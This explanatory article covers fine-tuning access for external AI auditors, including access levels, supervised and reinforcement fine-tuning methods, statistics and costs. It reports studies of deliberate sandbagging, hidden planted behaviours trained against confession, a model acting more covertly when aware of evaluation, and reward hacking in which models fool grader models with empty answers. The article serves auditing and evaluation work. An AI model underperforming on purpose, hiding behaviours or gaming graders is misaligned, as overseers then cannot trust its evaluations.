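# Fine-tuning access for external AI auditors: methods, evidence and safeguards

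## What is fine-tuning access, and why do auditors ask for it?

Fine-tuning access is the permission and tools to further train a copy of a developer's AI model. The external auditors who ask for it, whom many papers call evaluators, are people or organizations outside the developer that test a model and report on its risks. Usually, they can only send the model prompts and read its answers. With fine-tuning access, they can also train a copy using worked examples or a score, then test what the tuned copy can do.

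### How training changes a model

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

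Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the standard loss adds up, token by token, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A correct token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. The gradient lists, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Training software computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

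The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train a model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, takes weeks or months of computation on billions or trillions of examples and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model with much less computation. Its methods include supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the desirable ones and penalises the others. Safety training, which makes a model refuse harmful requests and behave as the developer intends, is part of post-training. An auditor who fine-tunes a model applies the same methods again for a different purpose.

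Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, and each tuned copy takes up as much storage as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which reduces both by freezing the original weights and training only a small add-on, called an adapter. The weights in one layer form a grid *W*. The adapter adds the product of two thin grids, *B* and *A*, so the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. The narrow dimension of the thin grids is called the rank. In GPT-3, a square grid 12,288 wide holds about 151 million weights, while a rank-4 adapter for it has 2 × 12,288 × 4, or 98,304. *B* starts at zero, so the tuned copy is identical to the original before training begins.

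Hu and colleagues attached adapters to only some of GPT-3's weight matrices, which cut the file saved for each tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. On the models they tried, quality matched or beat full fine-tuning. They used the standard language tasks of 2021, though, and expected harder tasks to need more trainable weights. Adapters are practical for audits because the developer can keep one copy of the model on its own servers, attach the auditor's adapter for the tests, and remove it afterwards.

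### Degrees of access

The usual terms come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities behind each output token. White-box access is unrestricted, and includes the weights, gradients, activations (the values that the units take while the model processes an input) and the freedom to fine-tune. The paper also describes "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 already worked partly like this, since customers could train the model without having its weights.

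Researchers disagree about where fine-tuning belongs on this scale. Casper and colleagues include it only at de facto white-box access and above. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3. It classes fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box and fine-tuning with the auditor's own loss function as white-box. An audit report that mentions "grey-box access" may therefore describe an auditor who could fine-tune the model or one who could not.

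A list of permitted operations is less ambiguous than a label such as "black-box" or "white-box". *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) lists five categories: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and receiving background material such as training data. The paper divides fine-tuning by what the researcher controls.

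- Supervised fine-tuning: the researcher supplies examples and the model learns to reproduce them.
- Fine-tuning with a custom loss: the researcher also writes the objective, for instance by adding a penalty for some behaviour. Bucknall and Trager include here the option of freezing parts of the model.
- Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning: the researcher supplies a reward, and the model learns to produce answers that earn more of it. This often takes several training steps and a second model to estimate the reward.

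The taxonomy accompanies a review of 66 safety papers and interviews with 12 AI researchers. The papers lean towards insiders, as 37 came from researchers at private firms and 32 studied models to which the researchers had internal access. The interviews show more about outsiders. Seven interviewees, all at academic labs, told Bucknall and Trager that access had shaped which projects they took on.

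Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build research interfaces that offer at least supervised fine-tuning, with more flexible kinds for trusted researchers who can show a need. They also want developers to disclose the details of the training algorithm behind the interface. Auditors need these details to interpret their results. If an auditor tunes two companies' models on the same examples and one changes far more than the other, an outsider without the details cannot tell whether the difference comes from the models or from the companies' training procedures.

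### What prompts can miss

An auditor who can only prompt has a problem that more effort does not remove. Suppose the auditor scores how harmful the model's answer is, *h*(*x*), for each prompt *x* in a test set *S*. The worst score in the test set cannot exceed the worst score over the set *X* of all possible prompts:

$$\max_{x \in S} h(x) \le \max_{x \in X} h(x)$$

The audit measures the left side, but the public would like to know the right side. The left side is only a lower bound on the right, and the test results don't show how large the gap is. Auditors can't close the gap by testing every possible input. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. Even a thousand harmless answers are therefore weak evidence that the model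 can't give a harmful one.

Che and colleagues take their remedy from safety engineering, where designers make a building withstand several times the load they expect it to carry. The equivalent for a language model is to test it with attacks that alter its weights or activations, as well as with prompts. These attacks can reveal much more than prompts do. Che and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to lose hazardous biology knowledge, a procedure called unlearning. One version then scored 26% on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, about what guessing would give. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised the score only to 28%. The best of six attacks that altered weights or activations raised it to 66%, close to the 70% the model scored before unlearning. An auditor limited to the five prompt-based attacks would probably have reported that the knowledge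 was gone.

The 66% is the altered model's score, so it does not prove that some undiscovered prompt would draw the same answers from the unaltered model. Che and colleagues did find that models vulnerable to tampering also tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks, and that fine-tuning attacks were mostly more effective than prompt attacks. These patterns held across the models they tested but are not guaranteed to hold for others.

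Whether tuning reveals an ability or creates one also depends on what it means to have an ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally defines a model as *exhibiting* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative range of inputs for the task. The model *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the translations.

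A capability is *hidden* when the model has it but the tester does not know a prompt that brings it out. The same capability can therefore be hidden from an auditor but not from a developer who knows the right prompt. A capability can be hidden without any bad intent. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, so a tester who happened to write that way would have underrated them. Showing that a capability is absent is much harder than showing that it is present, because the right prompt may be one that nobody has tried.

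These definitions cover only what prompting can draw out of a model. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out capabilities a little fine-tuning could easily draw out, which matter if users can fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning also brings back the dictionary problem in a new form. Ten sample translations can hardly teach a model French, but a hundred thousand word pairs might, so an auditor has to consider how much the training data could have taught each tuned copy.

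### Is prompting enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough. They object that there are too many possible inputs to test, that testers' choice of prompts biases the results, and that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box access also tests the model together with the filters around it, so an auditor learns little about the model itself from a blocked answer. Their brief argument for fine-tuning in particular is that models pick up harmful knowledge from internet text during pretraining, developers try to suppress it afterwards, and a small amount of further training can bring it back. Most of their paper concerns other tools, such as stronger attacks and methods for reading a model's internals, and its title makes a stronger claim for white-box access in general than the evidence in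 2024 supported for fine-tuning alone.

Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways, such as input/output auditing, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. It is also irrelevant to fine-tuning, which does not require anyone to read source code.

In their 2023 interviews with researchers, Bucknall and Trager found that plain sampling was enough for many evaluations, because those evaluations only looked at behaviour. One interviewee saw "lots of low-hanging fruit" left for sampling. Still, Bucknall and Trager considered it preferable to have fine-tuning as well, and warned that sampling alone might not be enough for future models.

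Newer evidence partly supports the reply. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses at the behaviour. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With tools that used a second model to write many varied prompts, it succeeded in 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% of runs, more than with any tool that looked inside the model. So skilful prompting can beat some kinds of white-box access. But the gains largely disappeared on the hardest targets, which had learned their behaviour from sample conversations and had the strongest training against confession. None of the 13 tool configurations trained the target further, so the study did not compare prompting with fine-tuning.

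Auditors now have another reason to distrust prompt-based tests: models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment with OpenAI's o3 in which covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed the model's reasoning about being evaluated. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception before their release, lists fine-tuning access among the minimum that external evaluators should receive. The experiment is good evidence against taking black-box results at face value, but weaker evidence about fine-tuning, since the researchers edited the model's written reasoning and did not train it.

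### When tuning results bear directly on risk

The argument about prompts hardly matters for some models, because people other than the auditor can fine-tune them too. Casper and colleagues name three ways this can happen: the developer publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama 2; it keeps the weights but sells fine-tuning as a service, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5; or the weights are stolen or leaked. In each case, an audit without fine-tuning misses versions of the model that other people could make. Charnock and colleagues likewise regard fine-tuning access as especially valuable for models that downstream users can modify.

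The reason to test fine-tuning is clearest for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall the weights after release. Che and colleagues found no report that Meta's safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 included tampering with the weights before publishing them. For a closed model with no tuning service, the direct risk depends on how well the developer guards the weights. Tuning such a model still works as a stress test, but the results are weaker evidence of what an ordinary user could do.

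## How does an audit by supervised fine-tuning work?

An audit by supervised fine-tuning compares a model before and after training on correct answers. If the tuned copy does far better on new questions of the same kind, the original model was probably closer to having the ability than its test scores suggested. An audit of this kind usually has seven steps:

1. Choose an ability and a set of questions that measure it, with answers the auditor can score.
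2. Test the untuned model on those questions, using the best prompts available.
3. Collect correct worked answers (demonstrations) from experts or from another model.
4. Keep some questions for testing and train only on the others.
5. Train a copy of the model and save its weights at intervals. Each saved version is a checkpoint.
6. Test the checkpoints and compare the best one with the untuned model.
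7. Repeat the process on a control model, which the auditor has no reason to suspect.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes one such audit. A team acting as auditors had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming. For each model and test, the team looked for a question that Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 4 consistently got right and the model consistently got wrong. They trained the model on the correct answer to that one question for 64 epochs (passes over the training data), saved checkpoints along the way, and kept the one that scored highest on the test. Their control was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which they knew to be harmless.

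The control's score also rose after tuning, from 61% to 71% on a set of reasoning tasks, from 39% to 47% on a coding test and from 30% to 36% on difficult science questions. A gain after tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model was holding back, unless it is clearly larger than the control's gain.

### How training changes an answer

The standard loss is also called cross-entropy. For correct tokens with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.6, the costs are:

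$$-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0 \qquad\qquad -\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$$

Suppose a model usually answers maths problems with a bare number, and gives the token that would begin a worked solution a probability of 0.05. The demonstration starts with that token, so the loss on it is about 3.0. Training changes the weights until the token has a probability of 0.6 and a loss of about 0.51. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the worked solution becomes 0.6 / 0.05 = 12 times as likely, even if the other token probabilities stay the same.

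Later tokens depend on earlier ones. Once the model has begun a worked solution, it may already be good at continuing. If so, a little training can improve its answers to many questions that were not in the training data.

A token can also have a loss of 3.0 because the model hasn't learned it, such as the French word for an obscure tool. Training on that token teaches the model one word and hardly helps with others. The loss falls from 3.0 to 0.51 in both cases, so the auditor can't tell from a falling training loss whether the model already had the ability. Results on new questions are much better evidence. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for this difference between surfacing an ability and teaching it.

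### Making a fair comparison

The test questions have to differ in substance from the training examples. One of Taylor and colleagues' tests was noughts and crosses against a computer opponent that always replied in the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in its demonstration. After training on one game, a harmless model's score rose from 28% to 98%. Greenblatt and colleagues were more careful in their experiments on hidden abilities. They used 30% of each dataset for the auditor's training, a separate 20% for testing, and the remaining half to build the models they were studying.

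Auditors should also test the untuned model with the same demonstration in its prompt, because a demonstration often shows the expected format, such as how to call a software tool correctly, as well as the skill. If the untuned model then does as well as the tuned one, tuning has added nothing.

Even a fair comparison can mislead when the test is small. Suppose a model gains ten points on 100 questions. If 15 answers went from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If 25 improved and 15 got worse, the gain is still ten points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which counts only the questions whose result changed. Taylor and colleagues used it to confirm that their underperforming models did better when unlocked.

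Auditors can use control data as well as a control model. Greenblatt and colleagues tuned their models on answers from a much weaker model and found that scores still rose slightly on two of four tasks. This rise was small compared with the gain from good demonstrations, but some of the gain in an audit may therefore come from training itself, whatever the quality of the answers.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compares how easily a model learns different behaviours. Google's Gemma 3 27B had a known tendency to express distress. Training 5% of an adapter's weights was enough to bring it out, while two control behaviours, answering English questions in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence, needed at least 25%. This fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out existing behaviour more easily than it teaches new behaviour.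 However, answering in Greek may be a bigger change for any model. Training a model without the tendency on the same distress data would help check this.

Auditors can also use this before-and-after method to test properties other than ability. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends it for checking whether adapting a model to a new task has made it less fair, less robust or less compliant with its rules.

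### Good and bad demonstrations

Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations can fail to reveal an ability that good ones would reveal. Greenblatt and colleagues studied password-locked models, which perform well only if the prompt contains a password. After fine-tuning on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models beat Llama 7B but often stayed well below their performance with the password. Training on more Llama 7B answers did not close the gap.

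Greenblatt and colleagues apply this to Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model to bring out dangerous abilities. A low score in such a test may reflect the earlier model's limits, so an auditor should report how often the demonstrations are correct.

The number of examples needed depends on the task. In the same experiments, a handful of demonstrations was usually enough when the answer was a long text, but multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. This is probably because a multiple-choice answer gives the model one token to learn from, while a long text gives it hundreds.

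Taylor and colleagues chose a single demonstration because they expected it to raise the performance of harmless models less. An auditor should start with few examples to find out what a model could already do, but has reason to use many to find out what a determined user could train it to do.

### Training settings

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, the documentation for a commercial tuning service, the learning rate is usually the most important setting, and adapters typically need one about ten times higher than full fine-tuning. People who switch to adapters often forget to raise it. An auditor who makes this mistake may barely change the model and conclude that it lacks the ability being tested.

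Training too hard causes the opposite problem. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports that mild supervised training taught a skill efficiently, but aggressive training can damage unrelated abilities and even the target skill. The paper's explanation is that the model trains on text from the demonstrations but has to continue its own text in use, so it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

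The number of passes can even reverse the result. *Learning on the Job* (2025) trained a small Llama model on human-written solutions to the questions of a school maths test, then gave it the same test. After one full pass its score had dropped, apparently because it had picked up the very short style of the solutions before learning anything from their content. An auditor who stopped there would have concluded that tuning made the model worse. With more passes the model overfitted, meaning it memorised the training answers, so a later score would have shown how well it remembered them.

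Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters work less well when they cover only the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, even if the number of trained weights is the same. The best learning rate may also depend on the adapter's size, called its rank. Thinking Machines found that the best rate stays roughly constant when the software divides the adapter's output by its rank, while *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* reports that it shifts whenever the rank changes. Both can be right for different software, so an auditor who changes the rank should check the learning rate again.

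*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* finds that full fine-tuning and LoRA adapters change a model's weights in different ways, and that adapters make the model forget less. This is a point in favour of adapters for audits, because a tuned copy that has forgotten other skills may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

Taylor and colleagues' results suggest, by accident, how much these choices can matter. One of their five models was a copy of the control with extra layers that passed their input through unchanged. Before tuning, the two models were mathematically equivalent, and the padded copy scored 40% on the coding test while the control scored 39%. After tuning, the padded copy still scored 40%, but the control scored 47%. The team had picked the demonstration separately for each model and trained the padded copy at half the control's learning rate. Because the two models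 started with the same abilities, the seven-point gap must be due to those choices, the extra layers or chance.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Auditors save several checkpoints because nobody knows in advance how much training a model will need. Keeping the best one is reasonable if the aim is to find the limit of what the model can do. But if the auditor chooses the checkpoint by its test score and then reports that same score, the result is too high.

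Suppose training has no effect, and the model's true accuracy is 50% at all five checkpoints. On a test of 100 questions, chance typically moves a score by about five points. If the errors at each checkpoint are independent, the highest of the five scores will average about 56%. Checkpoints from one training run tend to make the same mistakes, so picking the highest score usually inflates the result by less than this. The inflation can still matter when the gain in dispute is five or ten points.

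Both teams used test scores to choose which result to report. Greenblatt and colleagues first averaged the scores over three training runs, which reduces the effect of chance. Taylor and colleagues included the untuned model among the options, so the reported score after tuning could not be lower than the starting score. No model's reported score fell on any test, but this would have been true even if training had been useless.

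The auditor can fix this by using three separate sets of questions, training the model on the first, choosing the checkpoint on the second and reporting the score on the third. They should choose the control model's checkpoint in the same way.

### What a tuning service must disclose

An auditor whose training runs on the developer's servers needs to know at least the following:

- **The exact model version.** The tuned copy and the untuned baseline must come from the same version, which should stay available so that others can repeat the test. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may also change a good deal in the weeks before release, in which case the audit describes a model that nobody will use.
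- **The algorithm and settings.** These include the learning rate, the number of passes, and the rank, scaling and position of any adapter. If the service sets them automatically, it should report the values it used.
- **Any filter on the training data.** A filter that removes dangerous examples is a sensible safeguard against misuse, but if it silently drops most of the auditor's demonstrations, the model will seem to lack an ability it never had a chance to show. Charnock and colleagues specifically list "unfiltered fine-tuning" as a form of access.
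- **Any filter on the tuned copy's answers.** Otherwise the auditor may mistake a blocked answer for a failed one.

Missing information about models has already harmed research. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned that the model had not been trained that way. Another team left OpenAI's InstructGPT out of a comparison with GPT-3 because they could not tell whether the two shared a base model. Bucknall and Trager think developers could share the details of a tuning procedure fairly safely, since these need not reveal anything about the underlying model.

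### When demonstrations fail

Models that reason at length before answering pose a particular difficulty, because each develops its own way of working through a problem. Taylor and colleagues warn that training on another model's demonstrations could disrupt this. It has happened in ordinary training. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on reasoning text from gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, made the Motif model worse at coding. The paper suggests that the gpt-oss reasoning was too different in detail and structure. In *Learning on the Job*, a model trained on another model's reasoning got stuck repeating the word "actually".

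Fine-tuning works better when the demonstrations are rewritten to suit the model. *Learning to Adapt SFT Data for Better Reasoning Generalization* (2026) trains a second model to do the rewriting and reports better reasoning across a range of tasks. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) finds that a model forgets less when the training text resembles its own, though none of the supervised methods it tested completely prevented forgetting when the text differed. So if a model's score falls after training on someone else's answers, the auditor has learned very little about whether the model has the ability.

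Some tasks have no good demonstrations. Nobody may be able to write a strong answer to an open-ended research problem, and a model's hidden abilities may exceed those of any expert the auditor could hire. Taylor and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning for such cases, provided the auditor can reliably judge the quality of answers that nobody could have written.

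## How does an audit by reinforcement fine-tuning work?

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the auditor supplies questions and a grader instead of demonstrations. The grader is a program or a second AI model that gives each answer a number, called the reward. The auditor only needs a way to score answers, not the skill to produce good ones. For example, an auditor who doesn't know how to speed up a program can still time two versions and see which is faster. The model trains on its own attempts, so another model's style can't disrupt its reasoning.

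According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a tuning service the company is winding down, the method works best when experts working separately would agree on the right answer. The answer should also be hard to guess. On a four-option multiple-choice question, a model guessing at random will be right at least once in eight attempts about 90% of the time, so training will mostly reward lucky guesses.

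### The training loop

Suppose an auditor wants to know how well a model can repair faulty computer programs. The grader runs each repaired program through a set of tests and gives it 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers, say eight, to each prompt in a batch. The software picks tokens partly at random, so the answers differ.
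2. The grader scores every answer.
3. The training software compares the scores within each group of eight and changes the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. The updated model attempts the next batch.

The auditor then tests the checkpoints on new faulty programs, with the same baseline and controls as in a supervised audit.

If the task involves tools, each answer is a whole working session. The model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model continues until it finishes or reaches its length limit. The grader may score only the end result. Each attempt needs a fresh copy of the environment, or the model may find files from an earlier attempt. Internet access can also reveal answers, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, blocked websites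 with published solutions when they trained OpenAI's gpt-oss on hacking puzzles.

### From scores to weight changes

A common method for the third step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It gives each answer an advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the rewards are):

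$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one answer in eight succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.3307. The advantages are:

$$A_{\text{success}} = \frac{1 - 0.125}{0.3307} \approx +2.65 \qquad\qquad A_{\text{failure}} = \frac{0 - 0.125}{0.3307} \approx -0.38$$

Some software uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which gives the success +2.47. With either formula, the lone success gets seven times the weight of each failure. If seven answers succeed and one fails, each success gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65.

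Leaving aside averaging and some limits on each update, the loss is the supervised loss with every answer weighted by its advantage:

$$L = -\sum_i A_i \sum_t \log P(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

Lowering this loss makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The limits stop a few lucky answers from changing the model too much at once. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes training two models to reason in Cantonese, used a typical limit: once a token in a good answer had become about 20% more likely, further increases no longer lowered the loss.

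Every token in the successful answer gets the same +2.65, including those in any mistaken steps. A demonstration gives the right token at every position, whereas a reward is a single number for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. Reinforcement learning therefore needs many more attempts to identify which parts of an answer affected the reward.

### Why rare successes defeat the method

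If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the mean of zero, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. (The software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) *F-GRPO* (2026) points out that a group also contributes nothing when every answer is correct.

If a model succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *G* answers contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*G*. At a 1% success rate and eight answers per group, this is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. The model learns nothing from the other 92% of groups, in which every answer fails.

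| Success rate | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups of 16 with a success | Groups of 64 with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |

This waste is common. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) describes a training run with 16 answers per prompt in which all 16 were wrong for nearly 45% of prompts early in training and still for about 35% at the end. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, describes one in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model could never do the task.

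A flat reward is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. The reward may also stay flat if the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, or if it deliberately avoids good answers. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained some models to avoid good answers deliberately.

The cause can also be as mundane as a low token limit. When Verma trained a model on a simple arithmetic puzzle, the first run cut off every answer at 256 tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the software cut off only about 3% of answers, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. An auditor who had stopped after the first run might have reported that the model couldn't do the puzzle. Reading a few dozen of its answers would have prevented this mistake.

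Auditors should also track the share of groups in which every answer gets the same score, because the average reward can make a run look better or worse than it is. Verma nearly stopped a healthy run on hard maths problems because 70% of its steps showed zero reward, although the model was learning steadily from the rest.

### Getting the first successes

One remedy is to add easier tasks. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small model to find a route through a network with ten branches, each ten points long. The model never succeeded at the start, and it didn't learn the task through ordinary reinforcement learning or three methods designed for tasks where success is rare. When half the training problems were smaller networks, with five branches of five points, the model learned to solve the large ones.

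When the easier problems included two-branch networks, the model learned to try two branches and then give up. A badly chosen set of easy tasks can therefore leave the reward on the hard ones at zero, though this result comes from one small model on an artificial puzzle and may not carry over to the tasks auditors care about.

Easier tasks also make an audit harder to interpret, because the model may learn the tested skill from them. Prakash and Buvanesh's model went from no successes to solving the task, so it may well have learned the skill from the smaller networks. This is a possible exception to Verma's argument that reinforcement learning can amplify successes but can't create them. If that argument always held, any gain would show that the original model already had some of the ability. An auditor who uses easier tasks should give the control model the same ones.

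Another remedy is partial credit. A grader could give 0.6 to a repaired program that passes six of ten tests, so that two failed repairs can earn different rewards. Two of the methods that failed for Prakash and Buvanesh also tried to reward intermediate steps, but they valued a step by how much it improved the chance of eventual success, which stayed at zero. Using a stronger model to estimate that chance produced some rewards, but the trained model still failed. Counting passed tests doesn't depend on eventual success. However, Verma warns that graded rewards give a model more ways to raise its score without solving the task.

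Larger groups help less than the table suggests. At a 1% success rate, 800 answers will contain about eight successes whether the auditor splits them into a hundred groups or ten. Larger groups let the software compare more of the failures with a success, but the auditor pays for every answer. A variant of GRPO called DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. *NGRPO* (2025) argues that this loses what the model could learn from its failures. Discarding groups also doesn't produce any new successes.

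The auditor can also start with supervised fine-tuning on a few demonstrations. If this raises the success rate from 1% to 10%, the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one success rises from 8% to 57%. Verma recommends a supervised stage anyway, because it exposes malformed data and other faults cheaply. The auditor should test the model between the two stages to measure how much of the gain came from the demonstrations. However, *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that OpenAI's service didn't let users combine the two methods.

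### When the model fools the grader

Reward hacking means earning a higher reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader, without getting better at the task. In an audit, it can make a model look more capable than it is.

Language-model graders are particularly easy to fool. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed. Their model had stopped solving problems and instead gave answers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the grader marked correct even though it had the correct answer for comparison. In later tests, GPT-4o accepted answers containing only punctuation up to 35% of the time. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports similar collapses in five of ten training runs on one maths dataset and three of ten on another, but none with a grader hardened against such tricks.

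*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that a model was more likely to learn to exploit grader errors on hard problems. The researchers first trained a small model to give a few empty answers of this kind, then ran reinforcement learning with graders that sometimes accepted them. The model came to exploit the grader in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. Under GRPO, a false success on a hard problem gets a very large advantage because it is often the only success in its group. Audits of dangerous abilities are especially vulnerable because they tend to use hard tasks. However, three runs without the planted empty answers showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

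Their study also suggests a check that auditors can make before training. For each kind of empty answer, auditors can estimate the number of undeserved rewards per training step by multiplying the number of answers in the step by how often the model gives that kind of answer and how often the grader accepts it. For example, if a step has 256 answers, the model gives the empty answer 2% of the time and the grader accepts it 60% of the time, the model will earn about three undeserved rewards per step. In all 12 runs where the model exploited a flaw, the first one it exploited was the one with the highest estimate.

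This check only covers flaws the auditor has thought of, so the final test needs a different grader from the one used in training. For maths, that could be a program that compares the final answer with the correct one. For program repair, it could be new tests and a person who reads some of the repairs. If the training reward rises but the final test score doesn't, the model has probably learned to exploit flaws in the training grader. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

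Reward hacking can also distort the choice of checkpoint. OpenAI's service keeps the three checkpoints with the highest reward on the validation questions, as scored by the customer's grader. If the model has learned to exploit flaws in that grader, the service may keep the checkpoints that exploit them most successfully.

### Data, computing and engineering costs

Reinforcement fine-tuning saves the auditor the work of writing answers. OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples, each with a prompt and whatever the grader needs to score the answer. Supervised fine-tuning can work with similar numbers, but each example has to include a good answer.

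Reinforcement fine-tuning takes much more computation than supervised fine-tuning, mainly because the model has to write so much text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that supervised tuning takes 6 × weights × tokens arithmetic operations, and GRPO takes 8 to 10 × weights × tokens. If the model writes eight answers per prompt, each as long as a demonstration, one pass through the prompts takes about 11 to 13 times as much arithmetic as supervised tuning.

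Even this understates the time needed. By the same estimate, writing the answers accounts for only a fifth to a quarter of GRPO's arithmetic, but it took more than 80% of the time in the main runs of *CantoneseLLM v2*. Writing was slow because a model produces one token at a time and the longest answers held up the rest.

There is a similar price gap between reinforcement and supervised fine-tuning. In an example log from OpenAI, one step of a 20-step run produced about 500 answers with 1.7 million tokens of reasoning and took 12 minutes, so 20 such steps would take about four hours. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists o4-mini at $100 an hour, so the run would cost about $400, plus the fees for any OpenAI model used as a grader. For supervised tuning, CostBench's *All OpenAI Fine-tuning Plans & Pricing* (2026) lists GPT-4o at $25 per million training tokens.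 Three passes over 300 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each would cost $22.50. The comparison is rough because the two models differ.

Auditors who run the training themselves can expect the computing time to vary widely. In *CERO* (2026), standard GRPO runs on models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights took about 18 to 37 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). The reinforcement stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, with models of 8 and 30 billion weights, took 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for all the project's earlier training.

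Failed attempts used another 775 GPU-hours. Three of the four main runs on the larger model failed. In the first, the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model computed different token probabilities, and the model's answers lost most of their variety. Another ran out of memory after two steps. An auditor doing supervised fine-tuning doesn't need to keep two such systems consistent, or to build a grader and a fresh environment for every attempt. For a small audit team, this extra engineering may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing.

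### What the auditor must be able to supply

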